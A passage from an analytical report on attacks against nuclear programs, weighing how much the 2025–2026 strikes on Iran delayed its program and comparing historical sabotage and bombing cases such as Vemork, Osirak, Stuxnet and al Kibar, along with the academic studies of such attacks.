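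The two accounts are consistent because the 2026 attacks did hit nuclear sites, but none compared with the 2025 assault on working enrichment plants. On 2 March Grossi told the IAEA (2026) board that he had no indication of damage to nuclear facilities. The next day, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, which the 2025 strikes had already crippled. Later the agency saw damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor, and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab, which the agency does not class as a nuclear facility. Israel struck a uranium-processing site in late March. According to Iran's state broadcaster (Press TV, *Iran condemns US attack on Darkhoveyn nuclear power plant construction site*, 2026), the United States hit a power station in July that Iran had barely begun to build.

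The attackers put more effort into places where Iran might have turned uranium into a weapon. The Jerusalem Post (2026), summarising a satellite-image analysis by Albright's institute, lists Taleghan 2, university laboratories in Tehran and a partly underground complex called Min Zadai. Israel's military said scientists at Min Zadai were developing key parts for nuclear weapons. Outsiders can see that the buildings are in ruins, but they depend heavily on the Israeli military's account of what went on inside.

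### How much time the attacks bought

Estimates of how far the attacks set back Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to "many years". CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* compares several made after the June 2025 attacks. In one, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment and Jeffrey Lewis thought that Iran could restart surviving centrifuges, build new ones and use an undeclared plant to finish enriching the uranium it already had. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes a much more pessimistic assessment of Iran's prospects, which Albright's institute published in May 2026.

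| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | 9 to 12 months to a bomb, up from 3 to 6 before June 2025; no further change from the 2026 war | Miami Herald |
| The Pentagon, after June 2025 | a setback of up to 2 years | Middle East Eye |
| Acton and Lewis | able to build a weapon in a year | CSIS |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | a setback of "many years" | CSIS |
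| Institute for Science and International Security, May 2026 | a low chance of completing a weapon even in 1 to 2 years; before June 2025, a high chance in under 6 months | Vilches Arguello |

Some of these figures are delays, and others are the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it seriously started trying. Subtracting the old American range from the new one gives a delay of about six months. The Pentagon and the Israeli commission put the delay much higher, and the director of the CIA reportedly agreed with the Israelis. Israeli spies had deeply penetrated Iran's military and government, so Israel's estimate deserves some weight. But both governments had just carried out the attack and had an interest in calling it a success. The lower American estimate is more persuasive in this respect, because it embarrassed the president whom the agencies serve. And if the June attacks had set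 Iran back many years, the nuclear case for another war eight months later was weak.

The American estimate did not change after two months of war in 2026, partly because American forces mostly attacked conventional weapons, arms factories and Iran's leaders. There were also few large nuclear targets left that anyone could destroy safely. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst who led American assessments of the program, told Reuters that the uranium was probably in underground sites too deep for American bombs. American officials considered sending soldiers to fetch it from Isfahan, which would have been very dangerous.

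"Nine months to a year" is the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it started a crash program, not a countdown that began in June 2025. By that estimate, a crash program started that month would have produced a bomb by about the middle of 2026. In May 2026 the agencies still gave the same range, so they had apparently seen no such progress. Fear of more bombing may have held Iran back. But the agencies had seen no order to build a bomb before the attacks either, and if there was still no order, we cannot conclude that the bombing is why Iran has no bomb.

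Albright's institute looked instead at whether Iran still had the people and workshops to turn highly enriched uranium into a reliable bomb. The 2026 war hit the workshops but left the uranium where it was, so it would change an estimate based on the workshops much more than one based mainly on the uranium. The institute also estimated Iran's chance of success, which an estimate of the time to a bomb leaves out. A team that has lost its most experienced members might finish on schedule but produce a device that does not work. Albright told Reuters that bombing cannot destroy knowledge but that "know-how certainly can be destroyed".

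This does not fully resolve the disagreement. The American estimate is for a finished bomb, so it should already allow for damage to the workshops. The institute argues that the estimate does not fit the destruction visible from space, but satellite images cannot show whether Iran moved its equipment out before a building was hit. The American agencies have secret sources as well as images, but we know their conclusions only from anonymous officials, who admitted that some assessments differ from the consensus. The attacks seem to have delayed a crude bomb by months, provided Iran can get at its uranium, and made a reliable one harder to build by an amount that nobody has measured.

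Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and other officials also argue that Iran has lost so many air defences that it could no longer protect its nuclear sites if it rushed to build a bomb. If they are right, the attacks have improved the chance of stopping Iran next time, but that helps only if the attackers can find the nuclear work and are willing to keep bombing.

### What inspectors can no longer see

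If inspectors lose track of a stock of uranium for long, they have to find and measure it all again, and they may never be sure what happened to it in the meantime. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's goal is to detect a diversion within a month. Iran had 440.9 kg of it, which by early December 2026 the IAEA had not seen for almost 18 months.

Inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites in stages. The IAEA pulled them out in June 2025 because of the bombing, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant at the end of August. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume elsewhere. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic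 Republic of Iran* (2026) records that inspectors still got into every unaffected facility at least once by late February 2026, apart from a power plant in the early stages of construction. The new war ended those visits. The agency inspected Bushehr in early June and again in the autumn, but in between it carried out no inspections in Iran for a whole quarter, as the EU (2026) complained in September.

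Iran blames the attackers. In November it told IAEA members that there was no "solid guarantee" that information from inspections would not help guide further attacks, because the United States sits on the agency's board and would learn the results. It also pointed out that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the program. The worry is reasonable, because Iran had declared all three sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, and a new inventory would show which tunnels held the uranium and whether it was still there.

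Still, Iran remains a member of the NPT and is legally required to accept inspections. Grossi told Iran in February 2026 that it could not make its cooperation conditional on an end to the threats against it, and Western governments say that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning. Iran also has something to gain from refusing. In February it offered access to the bombed sites as part of a bargain over sanctions, and in November Grossi said that Tehran was tying the inspectors' return to a wider agreement (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Iran had begun restricting inspectors in 2021, but the bombing made the loss of access far worse and gave Iran a better excuse for it.

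The enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan the day before the bombing shows how little the agency now knows. Iran says the attacks targeted the plant but has not reported its condition, so it may be destroyed, empty or ready to operate. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network there, which the attackers struck in June 2025. In November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant and still did not know its exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

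Satellites provide the best evidence that Iran has not resumed work. Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at any of the damaged facilities since June 2025. Albright's institute found no sign in May that Iran had restarted enrichment. This suggests that Iran did not respond to the bombing by openly rushing to restore what it had lost.

But in February the agency had seen activity at Natanz and Fordow whose purpose it could not determine, and regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. Iran had also started rebuilding at Taleghan 2, which Israel destroyed in 2024. By June 2025 Iranians had covered the ruin and were laying new foundations, according to Israel Hayom (2026), and Israel bombed the site again in March 2026. Grossi's statement did not cover Taleghan 2, because the original damage dated from 2024, but the new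 construction is evidence that Iran will sometimes rebuild a site linked to weapons.

A government that wanted to hide its nuclear work would not do it in the ruins of bombed sites, which are widely photographed. Iraq moved its work elsewhere after the attack on Osirak, and the obvious place for Iran to do the same is Pickaxe Mountain. A report in September 2026 raised alarm about the site, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026), and Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb it. Satellites can photograph the tunnel entrances there but not what is inside.

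### Iran's debate over leaving the treaty

Iranian politicians have talked increasingly openly about leaving the NPT. In September 2026, shortly after the IAEA's board took up a proposal to report Iran to the Security Council, members of parliament submitted a bill to withdraw, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The deputy speaker said that parliament would consider it. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that by mid-November members were also debating a change in nuclear doctrine. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that one member asked what use the treaty was after the attacks.

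As of 23 November, Iran's leadership apparently had not yet decided to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, at least in public. That day Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided to leave, according to the Russian parliamentary newspaper *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026). His remarks imply that parliament would wait for that decision. The treaty also requires three months' notice, so other governments would have some warning of a formal exit.

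Leaving the treaty would end the legal basis for the inspections it requires, including those at Bushehr. It might also give the United States and Israel a reason to attack again. Iran may therefore gain more by using the threat to leave as a bargaining tool than by leaving. The attacks have clearly made withdrawal easier to argue for in Tehran, but speeches in parliament are poor evidence that the attacks have persuaded the people who would order it.

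Another reason Iran's intentions are uncertain is that Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, is dead. Outsiders do not know whether his son and successor, Mojtaba, considers himself bound by the ruling or has concluded from two wars in nine months that Iran needs a bomb. If Iran let inspectors in, they could find out what has happened to the uranium and the Isfahan plant, but they would have a harder time discovering a secret order like the one Saddam gave in 1981.

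## Does secret sabotage work better than bombing?

Long before Israel bombed Iran in 2025, it tried to slow Iran's nuclear program through covert action, sometimes with the United States. Covert action here means sabotage, cyberattacks or killings in which the attacker tries to hide its role or at least keep it deniable. It is supposed to delay a program without provoking the target. A government whose machines keep breaking may blame its own engineers, and even if it suspects a foreign enemy, it can avoid a war by pretending that little has happened. The record partly supports this claim. Sabotage has usually caused delays of some months, and targets have seldom retaliated openly, but after the attacks of 2020 and 2021 Iran took nuclear steps that brought it closer to a bomb.

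### Heavy water in Norway, 1942–1944

German physicists trying to build a reactor during the Second World War needed a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. They chose heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and makes up only about 150 grams of each tonne of ordinary water. The only plant that made it in quantity was at Vemork in occupied Norway, where cheap hydroelectric power ran the world's largest facility for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen.

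*The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) describes four Allied operations. The first, in November 1942, failed when two gliders carrying British soldiers and one of the aircraft towing them crashed in bad weather. Forty-one men died in the crashes or were killed by the Germans. In February 1943 nine Norwegian soldiers got into the heavy water plant and blew up the concentration equipment, which stopped production for five months. The Germans then improved security so much that British planners thought a second such raid would be extremely difficult.

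In November 1943, the Americans sent 173 bombers to attack the heavy water plant at Vemork, Norway. They killed 21 Norwegians and badly damaged the factory and power station, but hardly touched the heavy water equipment in the cellar. An earlier ground raid by nine men had done more damage to that equipment and killed nobody. After the bombing, though, Germany gave up production at Vemork and decided to move its heavy water stocks home. In February 1944, three Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them, killing 14 Norwegians and four German soldiers.

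Jomar Brun, a Norwegian engineer who had run the heavy water plant, calculated that Germany received 2.5 tonnes of heavy water instead of the five it could have had. But the shortage did not delay a German bomb. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Germany had dropped its bomb project by the autumn of 1942, because the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years. The first Allied operation against the plant came after Germany had dropped the project. Germany continued with a smaller project to build a reactor, mainly to power submarines. The historian Ole Kristian Grimnes thinks the shortage of heavy water was one reason this project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, along with its low priority and the bombing of German laboratories.

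Germany had no bomb project within months of success, so the months lost at Vemork did not prevent a German victory, although Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* suggests they may have. Grimnes doubts that Germany could have finished a bomb in time even with top priority, since the United States, with far greater resources, had none ready until July 1945. A book review in Physics World adds that relying on heavy water was a mistake, because graphite would have worked just as well.

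The Allies could not have known this in 1943, and the raids were a sensible precaution. Grimnes also credits the raids with easing British and American fears of a German bomb. But the case shows how easily an attacker can misjudge what a raid achieved, even when it destroys the target completely. We can't use it to judge whether such attacks provoke a rival, because the two sides were already fighting a total war.

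### Israel against Egypt and Iraq

Israel's first campaign of this kind targeted Egypt's rocket program in peacetime. In July 1962 Egypt test-fired missiles that German engineers, some of them veterans of Hitler's weapons programs, had helped design. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, set out to frighten the Germans away. Heinz Krug, who ran a Munich company that supplied the project, disappeared that September. In November one parcel bomb maimed a leading engineer's secretary, and another killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory.

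The campaign became public in March 1963, when Swiss police arrested two men who had threatened a scientist's daughter. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion feared for Israel's relations with West Germany, which was quietly supplying Israel with arms. The head of Mossad, Isser Harel, quarrelled with him and resigned. Israeli military intelligence had concluded that Harel was exaggerating the danger, because the rockets had no working guidance system. Over the next few years, West Germany drew many of the scientists home with job offers, and the program faded.

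The threats probably made those offers more attractive, but we cannot separate the effects of fear, money and Egypt's technical failures. The harm from exposure is clearer. Egypt did not go to war over the parcel bombs, but exposure nearly damaged Israel's relations with a government it needed, and that government then did much to solve the problem peacefully.

Israel used similar methods against Iraq. In April 1979, explosives damaged parts of the Osirak reactor in a warehouse on the French coast, shortly before they were due to be shipped to Iraq. An unknown group of environmentalists claimed responsibility, but most historians attribute the attack to Mossad. France repaired the damage, and Iraq's program was delayed by some months. In June 1980, an unidentified killer murdered Yahya al-Mashad, an Egyptian physicist who worked for Iraq's nuclear program, in a Paris hotel. Israel has never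 admitted to either attack.

Neither attack persuaded Israel's leaders that they could leave the reactor alone, and they still bombed it. The sabotage may have given Begin a few more months to do so before the reactor started up.

As far as anyone has found, Iraq did not respond to these covert attacks with a crash program. Saddam kept his best physicist in jail until after the open raid of 1981. This is the best evidence in the Iraqi case that covert action provokes less than bombing. But Saddam also had less reason to look for another route to a bomb in 1980, when his reactor was still on its way, than after the raid in June 1981 had destroyed it.

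### Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Sabotage ideally causes damage that the victim cannot explain, and Stuxnet came closer to this than any earlier operation. Aanonsen (2025) recounts in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that President George W. Bush was unhappy with his two choices on Iran, backing an Israeli air strike or relying on talks that might fail. He asked for a third option, and American and Israeli agencies developed Stuxnet, a worm that made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. Iranian managers at first blamed human error.

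In late 2009 and early 2010, IAEA cameras at the plant's doors recorded workers carrying out crates of broken centrifuges. European diplomats put the number at 900 to 1,000, according to *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* (Warrick, Washington Post). *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reached a similar figure from the IAEA's quarterly reports. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, so it lost more than a tenth of them. Up to 10% broke in a normal year, but this time about a year's worth of failures came within months, mostly in one section of the plant. Albright and his co-authors considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not confirm it.

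Yet the plant's production of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when the breakage was worst, and then held steady. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, says production rose from 80 to 120 kg a month during the attack. Iran stopped enrichment for up to a week in November 2010, which Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) thought the worm might have caused, but the monthly average still went up. One diplomat told Warrick that the Iranians "were determined that the IAEA's reports would not show any drop in production".

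Despite these figures, Stuxnet may have delayed Iran, which might have produced even more enriched uranium without the attack. In February 2010 Iran was enriching uranium in 23 groups of 164 centrifuges, or nearly 3,800 machines. If Stuxnet kept another 1,000 from working at the same rate for a year, Iran lost roughly the equivalent of three months' output. The loss may have been smaller, since many of the broken machines had been spinning without uranium, or larger, since the attack used up spare machines and discouraged Iran from expanding the plant.

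That last effect is the main reason Albright's institute thought the worm had achieved something. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) summarises a February 2011 update in which the institute called Stuxnet's effect "significant" because the attack had delayed the plant's growth and used up a limited supply of centrifuges. But the update also concluded that Stuxnet had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. American officials were more positive, estimating that the whole cyber campaign, which included Stuxnet, had set Iran back by a year and a half to two years.

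Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is more sceptical and finds the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She notes that the plant's performance rose year after year. She concedes that growth might have been faster without the worm, so her view of its effect on uranium enrichment is closer to that of Albright's institute than it first appears. She also concludes that the attack was "of net benefit to Iran" if its government wanted a bomb, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* She argues that Iran learned to protect its plants, while the rest of the world believed the program had suffered a major setback and left it "to progress quietly".

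The point about protection is convincing, but the claim that the world relaxed is much less so. The UN Security Council imposed new sanctions on Iran in June 2010, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. Belief in a delay may also have been useful in itself, because one purpose of the operation was to keep Israel from bombing Iran. Israel held off for another 15 years, though we cannot say how much of that was due to the worm.

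Supporters could also argue that the sabotage gave diplomats time to reach the 2015 agreement, though the extra time did not clearly help the diplomats. The Cato Institute notes that Iran had 164 centrifuges running when it offered to open its program to intrusive inspections in 2003, while the 2015 agreement let it keep 5,060. Between 2008 and 2013, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 to 8,271 kg.

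Stuxnet stayed secret for about a year. The worm spread far beyond Natanz, to more than 100,000 computers, and security companies discovered it in the summer of 2010. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that it had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". He had good reason to play it down, since a government that announces a humiliating attack comes under pressure to avenge it. Iran later carried out its own covert cyberattacks on American banks and Saudi Arabia's state oil company. The Cato Institute describes these as a response to Stuxnet, though new sanctions had given Iran another motive by then.

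### The killing of Fakhrizadeh and the move to 60%

While the worm was active, attackers in Tehran were also killing scientists. They murdered four between January 2010 and January 2012, and Iran blamed Israel. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, was injured in November 2010 but escaped from his car. Less than three months later Iran put him in charge of its atomic energy organisation, which runs the whole civil program, and the attack helped him get the job. Israel killed him in June 2025.

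It is hard to say how long such killings delay a weapons program. A program can train replacements for most of its physicists, but it may lose a good deal if the victim is one of the few people who know how the parts of a weapon fit together. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was probably one of those people, since Western agencies believed he had led the warhead work that Iran halted in 2003. But when he was shot dead east of Tehran on 27 November 2020, those agencies thought Iran had no active weapons program, so there was no known weapons work for his death to delay.

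Four days after the killing, Iran's parliament hurried through a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20% and install more advanced centrifuges. The law also required it to end the IAEA's wider inspection rights unless sanctions were lifted within about two months. President Hassan Rouhani's government objected that the law would damage diplomacy, but it began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and cut back inspections in February. The IAEA lost the ability to monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops more than four years before the bombing, because of a law passed after a covert killing.

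Iran's hardliners had drafted the bill before Fakhrizadeh died, and Iran had been breaking the limits of the 2015 agreement since 2019 in response to American sanctions, so the killing was partly a pretext. But it also constrained Rouhani's government. Joe Biden had just won the American presidency after promising to return to the agreement, and Rouhani wanted to avoid new provocations until Biden took office. The killing gave Rouhani's opponents an argument that he could not easily resist.

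The next attack came on 11 April 2021, during talks to revive the agreement, when an explosion cut the power at Natanz. The Intercept (2021) reported conflicting accounts of the cause, the damage and how quickly Iran could recover. Some intelligence officials told American reporters that recovery would take at least nine months. Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, a level it had never attempted, and it began within the week.

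Enriching uranium to 60% brought Iran much closer to bomb material, because uranium at that level needs little further enrichment. The explosion may have set production at Natanz back nine months, but if it also led Iran to make 60% uranium that it would not otherwise have made, it left Iran with a shorter breakout time than before. All of the 440.9 kg of 60% uranium that inspectors have been unable to check since June 2025 was made after Iran decided to enrich to that level.

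It is unclear whether Iran would have enriched uranium to 60% without the attack. Iran had almost no civil use for the material, but talks in Vienna had begun five days earlier, and a growing stock gave it strong leverage. Iran also kept producing the material for four years, long after any wish for revenge over one explosion would have faded. But the December 2020 law required only 20%, and the government had not announced any plan for 60% before the attack. Rouhani presented the move as a response to the sabotage. The explosion very likely determined when Iran began enriching to 60%, and may have determined whether it did so at all. American sanctions better explain why Iran was escalating in the first place.

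An earlier explosion at Natanz had a more lasting effect. In July 2020 a blast and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, according to The Intercept. That was heavy damage for sabotage. In September Iran announced that it would build a replacement "in the heart of the mountains" nearby. That project became the tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, which the bombers did not strike in June 2025.

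### What the attacker gives up for secrecy

Deniability seems to discourage open retaliation. Iran promised revenge for Fakhrizadeh's killing but did not fire missiles at Israel from its own territory until April 2024, in a different dispute. Syria did not retaliate when Israel bombed its reactor in 2007 without publicly acknowledging the attack. But when Israel openly bombed Iran in June 2025, Iran fired back within a day. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, whose work Aanonsen reviews, suggest that cyberattacks can also relieve the pressure on a government to use ordinary force. Iran's nuclear steps in 2021 may fit this idea, since enriching more uranium was a way to answer an attack without starting a war.

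The need for secrecy limits how much damage the attacker can do. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, Lindsay and Kello debate whether Stuxnet marked a revolution in conflict. The political scientist Jon Lindsay explains that the worm worked only as long as nobody noticed it, so its designers had to degrade the plant gradually. Breaking every centrifuge at once would have exposed the operation. It was also expensive. The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran, on top of what the intelligence agencies had already spent building up their skills. Lindsay had argued in an earlier article that such weapons slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones and do little to help the weak against the strong.

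Lennart Maschmeyer, another scholar in Aanonsen's review, argues more generally that improving a cyberattack's speed, power or control usually harms the other two, and that secrecy conflicts with all three. Healey replies that attacks so far have been mild because governments have not wanted to risk more. That may be true, but a government willing to risk a much more destructive attack has less reason to act covertly.

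Secret methods also tend to be exposed, and then they are hard to reuse. Iran could repair the flaws that Stuxnet exploited, with free help from security companies around the world. Because targets can fix flaws they know about, Lindsay thinks cyberattacks make poor threats, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Targets adapt to physical sabotage too. German guards made Vemork harder to enter after the 1943 sabotage, and Iran dug into a mountain after the sabotage in 2020.

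Bombing has disabled far more machines than sabotage. The strikes of June 2025 put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action, against about 1,000 for Stuxnet. The difference in delay is much smaller, perhaps six months against something between three months and two years, and Stuxnet killed nobody. Stuxnet also left the inspectors in place, so outsiders could count the broken machines and their replacements. Sabotage does not always have this advantage, since the killing of Fakhrizadeh led to the IAEA losing much of its access. It depends on whether the target's leaders feel able to ignore the attack, which is much harder when a scientist has been killed and given a state funeral than when centrifuges have broken.

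## What do comparisons across many attacks show?

Arguments about any single attack depend on a guess about what would have happened without it. Political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing many attacks. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps wrote the two main studies, one on when states attack nuclear programs and the other on whether the attacks cause delay. They concluded that peacetime attacks had caused modest delays and that wartime attacks had mostly been less effective. But they counted only two peacetime attacks, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and scholars still disagree about the effect of the one on Iraq.

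### When states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, gathered the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised it but it never took place, asked another government to help with it, or argued for it in private. In the 1970s, for instance, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, and the Americans declined. Cases like this matter because nobody can tell from a list of attacks alone why other programs were not attacked.

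*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* found three things that made states more likely to attack or consider it: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly authoritarian government in the target, and sharply different foreign policy interests. According to the paper's entry in FORRT's open-science catalogue, Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. That gives a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8 on the model's own scale, so a violent history almost certainly goes with a higher risk of attack, but the effect could be small or very large. The rerun confirmed the arithmetic but did not test whether the result would hold under different assumptions.

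In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel first bombed Iran's nuclear plants 13 years later, the year after the two countries began exchanging direct fire. This offers rough support for the theory, though the same hostility may have caused both the exchanges and the bombing.

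Other scholars think the progress of the program matters more. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) built a mathematical model in which one state works on a bomb while another watches with imperfect intelligence. If they cannot agree on a deal, the watching state waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. It may misjudge the moment, and so be surprised by a bomb or start a mistaken war. Bas and Coe concluded that, contrary to earlier studies, a program's progress and rivals' estimates of it explain most of what happened in the historical cases. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared many countries and also found a link between progress towards a bomb and the outbreak of armed conflict.

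In *All Options on the Table*, Whitlark (2021) argues that individual leaders' beliefs best explain when governments choose preventive force. In 2007, Israel bombed Syria's reactor but did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites. Ehud Olmert was prime minister throughout, so his general willingness to use preventive force cannot explain the difference, and he must have judged the two targets differently.

### Whether attacks cause delay

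Kreps and Fuhrmann's other study, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), examined 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 in which a state used force against facilities connected with a nuclear weapons program, intending to delay the bomb. They counted an attack as a success if it delayed the target's ability to build one. They concluded that attacks were more useful than sceptics say but less productive than advocates claim. The wartime attacks did worse because aircraft often missed, or because the attackers did not know where the important sites were.

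Only the raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 count as peacetime attacks, so the other 14 must have been wartime ones. That is a broad use of "wartime". American missiles hit an Iraqi enrichment site in January 1993, almost two years after the Gulf War, to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, and American and British forces attacked Iraq again in December 1998. Both episodes belonged to a long conflict that the Gulf War had left unresolved, but neither was part of a full-scale war.

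The sixteen attacks also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Fuhrmann's list of attacks on countries without nuclear weapons, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, covers the programs of only four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Allied forces attacked Germany's heavy water supply in Norway several times, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s. Fuhrmann describes the Bushehr raids as part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy and industry. If so, they tell us little about what a government can achieve when it sets out to stop a rival from building a bomb.

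Scholars can also disagree about the same attack. Fuhrmann writes that the 1993 missile strike significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, writes that the Iraqi weapons effort was dormant when the Americans attacked it in 1993 and 1998. Reiter is more convincing, since Iraq's nuclear weapons program had ended in 1991. There was no active program to slow down, though the missiles may have wrecked machinery that Iraq could have used later.

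Reiter's review, which also covers biological and chemical weapons, is more negative and concludes that limited strikes are generally ineffective. He gives two main reasons. The first is that attackers have often hit countries that were not close to getting the weapon, such as Germany during the Second World War and Sudan in 1998, when the United States fired missiles at a factory on weak evidence that it made chemical weapons. The second is that governments that expect an attack bury their plants, duplicate them and keep their locations secret. After 1981, Saddam consulted the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, about how to build hidden facilities that could survive bombing.

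The first problem is bad intelligence, which Reiter shows can lead governments to underestimate or overestimate a weapons program. In July 1949 the CIA expected no Soviet bomb until mid-1951, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. The day before China's first test in 1964, the agency expected it within six to eight months. In 2003 the United States overestimated Iraq's weapons programs. Because of such errors, a government may act too late or attack a country that was not building anything.

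Much of Reiter's disagreement with Kreps and Fuhrmann comes from which attacks they count. An attack cannot delay a program that was not making progress toward a bomb, so each such case makes force look less effective in Reiter's review. Including these cases is fair for measuring how often governments have wasted an attack, but less useful for estimating what bombing would do to a program that was close to a bomb. There are very few cases of that kind.

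START, a research consortium on terrorism, has compiled a newer database of 80 attacks on nuclear facilities, but researchers built it to study the threat from terrorists. Adding those attacks to the 16 would enlarge the sample but add no information about states. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are more relevant, but they happened too late for Kreps and Fuhrmann's study, and there is still no agreement on how much they delayed Iran's program.

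### Syria, the most favourable case

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a secret reactor at al Kibar in Syria. North Korea had helped build it, and it had not yet started up, so it had made no plutonium. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush refused. He later wrote that his air force could have destroyed the target easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or public justification "would create severe blowback". After the Israeli raid, Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep the IAEA and others from learning more. Few leaders condemned the attack, Syria did not retaliate, and Israel did not officially admit responsibility until 2018. Nobody has found evidence that Syria rebuilt the reactor.

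Fuhrmann and Kreps say Israel's attacks on Syria and Iraq succeeded because each country had concentrated its nuclear facilities in one place. They add that both countries depended on foreign help, and that an attack can make suppliers less willing to give more. These conditions help explain why neither country rebuilt its reactor. But since both countries shared them, the conditions cannot explain why Iraq went on to start a secret weapons program while Syria, as far as anyone knows, did not.

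| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Main facilities in one place | yes | yes |
| Outside supplier | France | North Korea |
| Reactor running | no | no |
| Reactor declared to inspectors | yes | no |
| Israel claimed the attack | at once | after more than ten years |
| Reactor rebuilt | no | no evidence of it |
| New weapons work | secret enrichment office within seven months | none known |

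The most important difference may be that both sides kept quiet about the attack on Syria's reactor. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could pretend that there had been no reactor, so nobody in Damascus had to demand revenge. Saddam could not do this, because the whole world knew about his reactor and the enemy that destroyed it boasted of the attack.

But Israel's silence worked partly because Syria had been building the reactor in secret, and Assad could not complain about its loss without admitting that it existed. An attacker cannot count on the same silence when the other government has announced the project and is proud of it.

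Syria was also poorer than Iraq and had fewer resources for a new program. Iraq still had Jafar, its leading physicist, and enough oil money to employ thousands of people on enrichment. Assad might not have been able to start again without North Korea, even if he had wanted to. With only two cases, we cannot separate the effect of Israel's silence from that of Syria's weakness. The single site and the outside supplier best explain the loss of the reactor, while silence and weakness together probably explain why no new program followed.

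Even the good result is not completely certain. A HuffPost commentary four years after the raid cautioned that Israel might not have destroyed every vital part of the project, though Syria posed no nuclear threat at that point. Outsiders also saw no weapons program in Iraq in 1983, when one existed. Syria's civil war began in 2011 and would have disrupted any large secret project, so we have only about four years of peacetime evidence of how Syria behaved after the attack.

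### The problem of chosen targets

Attackers do not choose their targets at random, so the record of past attacks is hard to apply to other cases. Suppose bombing could cripple only four of ten weapons programs. If governments can identify those four and attack no others, every recorded attack will be a success. A government facing one of the other six would be badly misled if it took that perfect record as its own chance of success.

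Real governments are worse at telling the difference, but they try. Reiter reports that the US Air Force opposed bombing North Korea's program as early as 1993 because it feared that American intelligence had missed important parts of it. The attack never took place, so it does not appear in the record as a failure. Fuhrmann writes that the United States also held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too serious.

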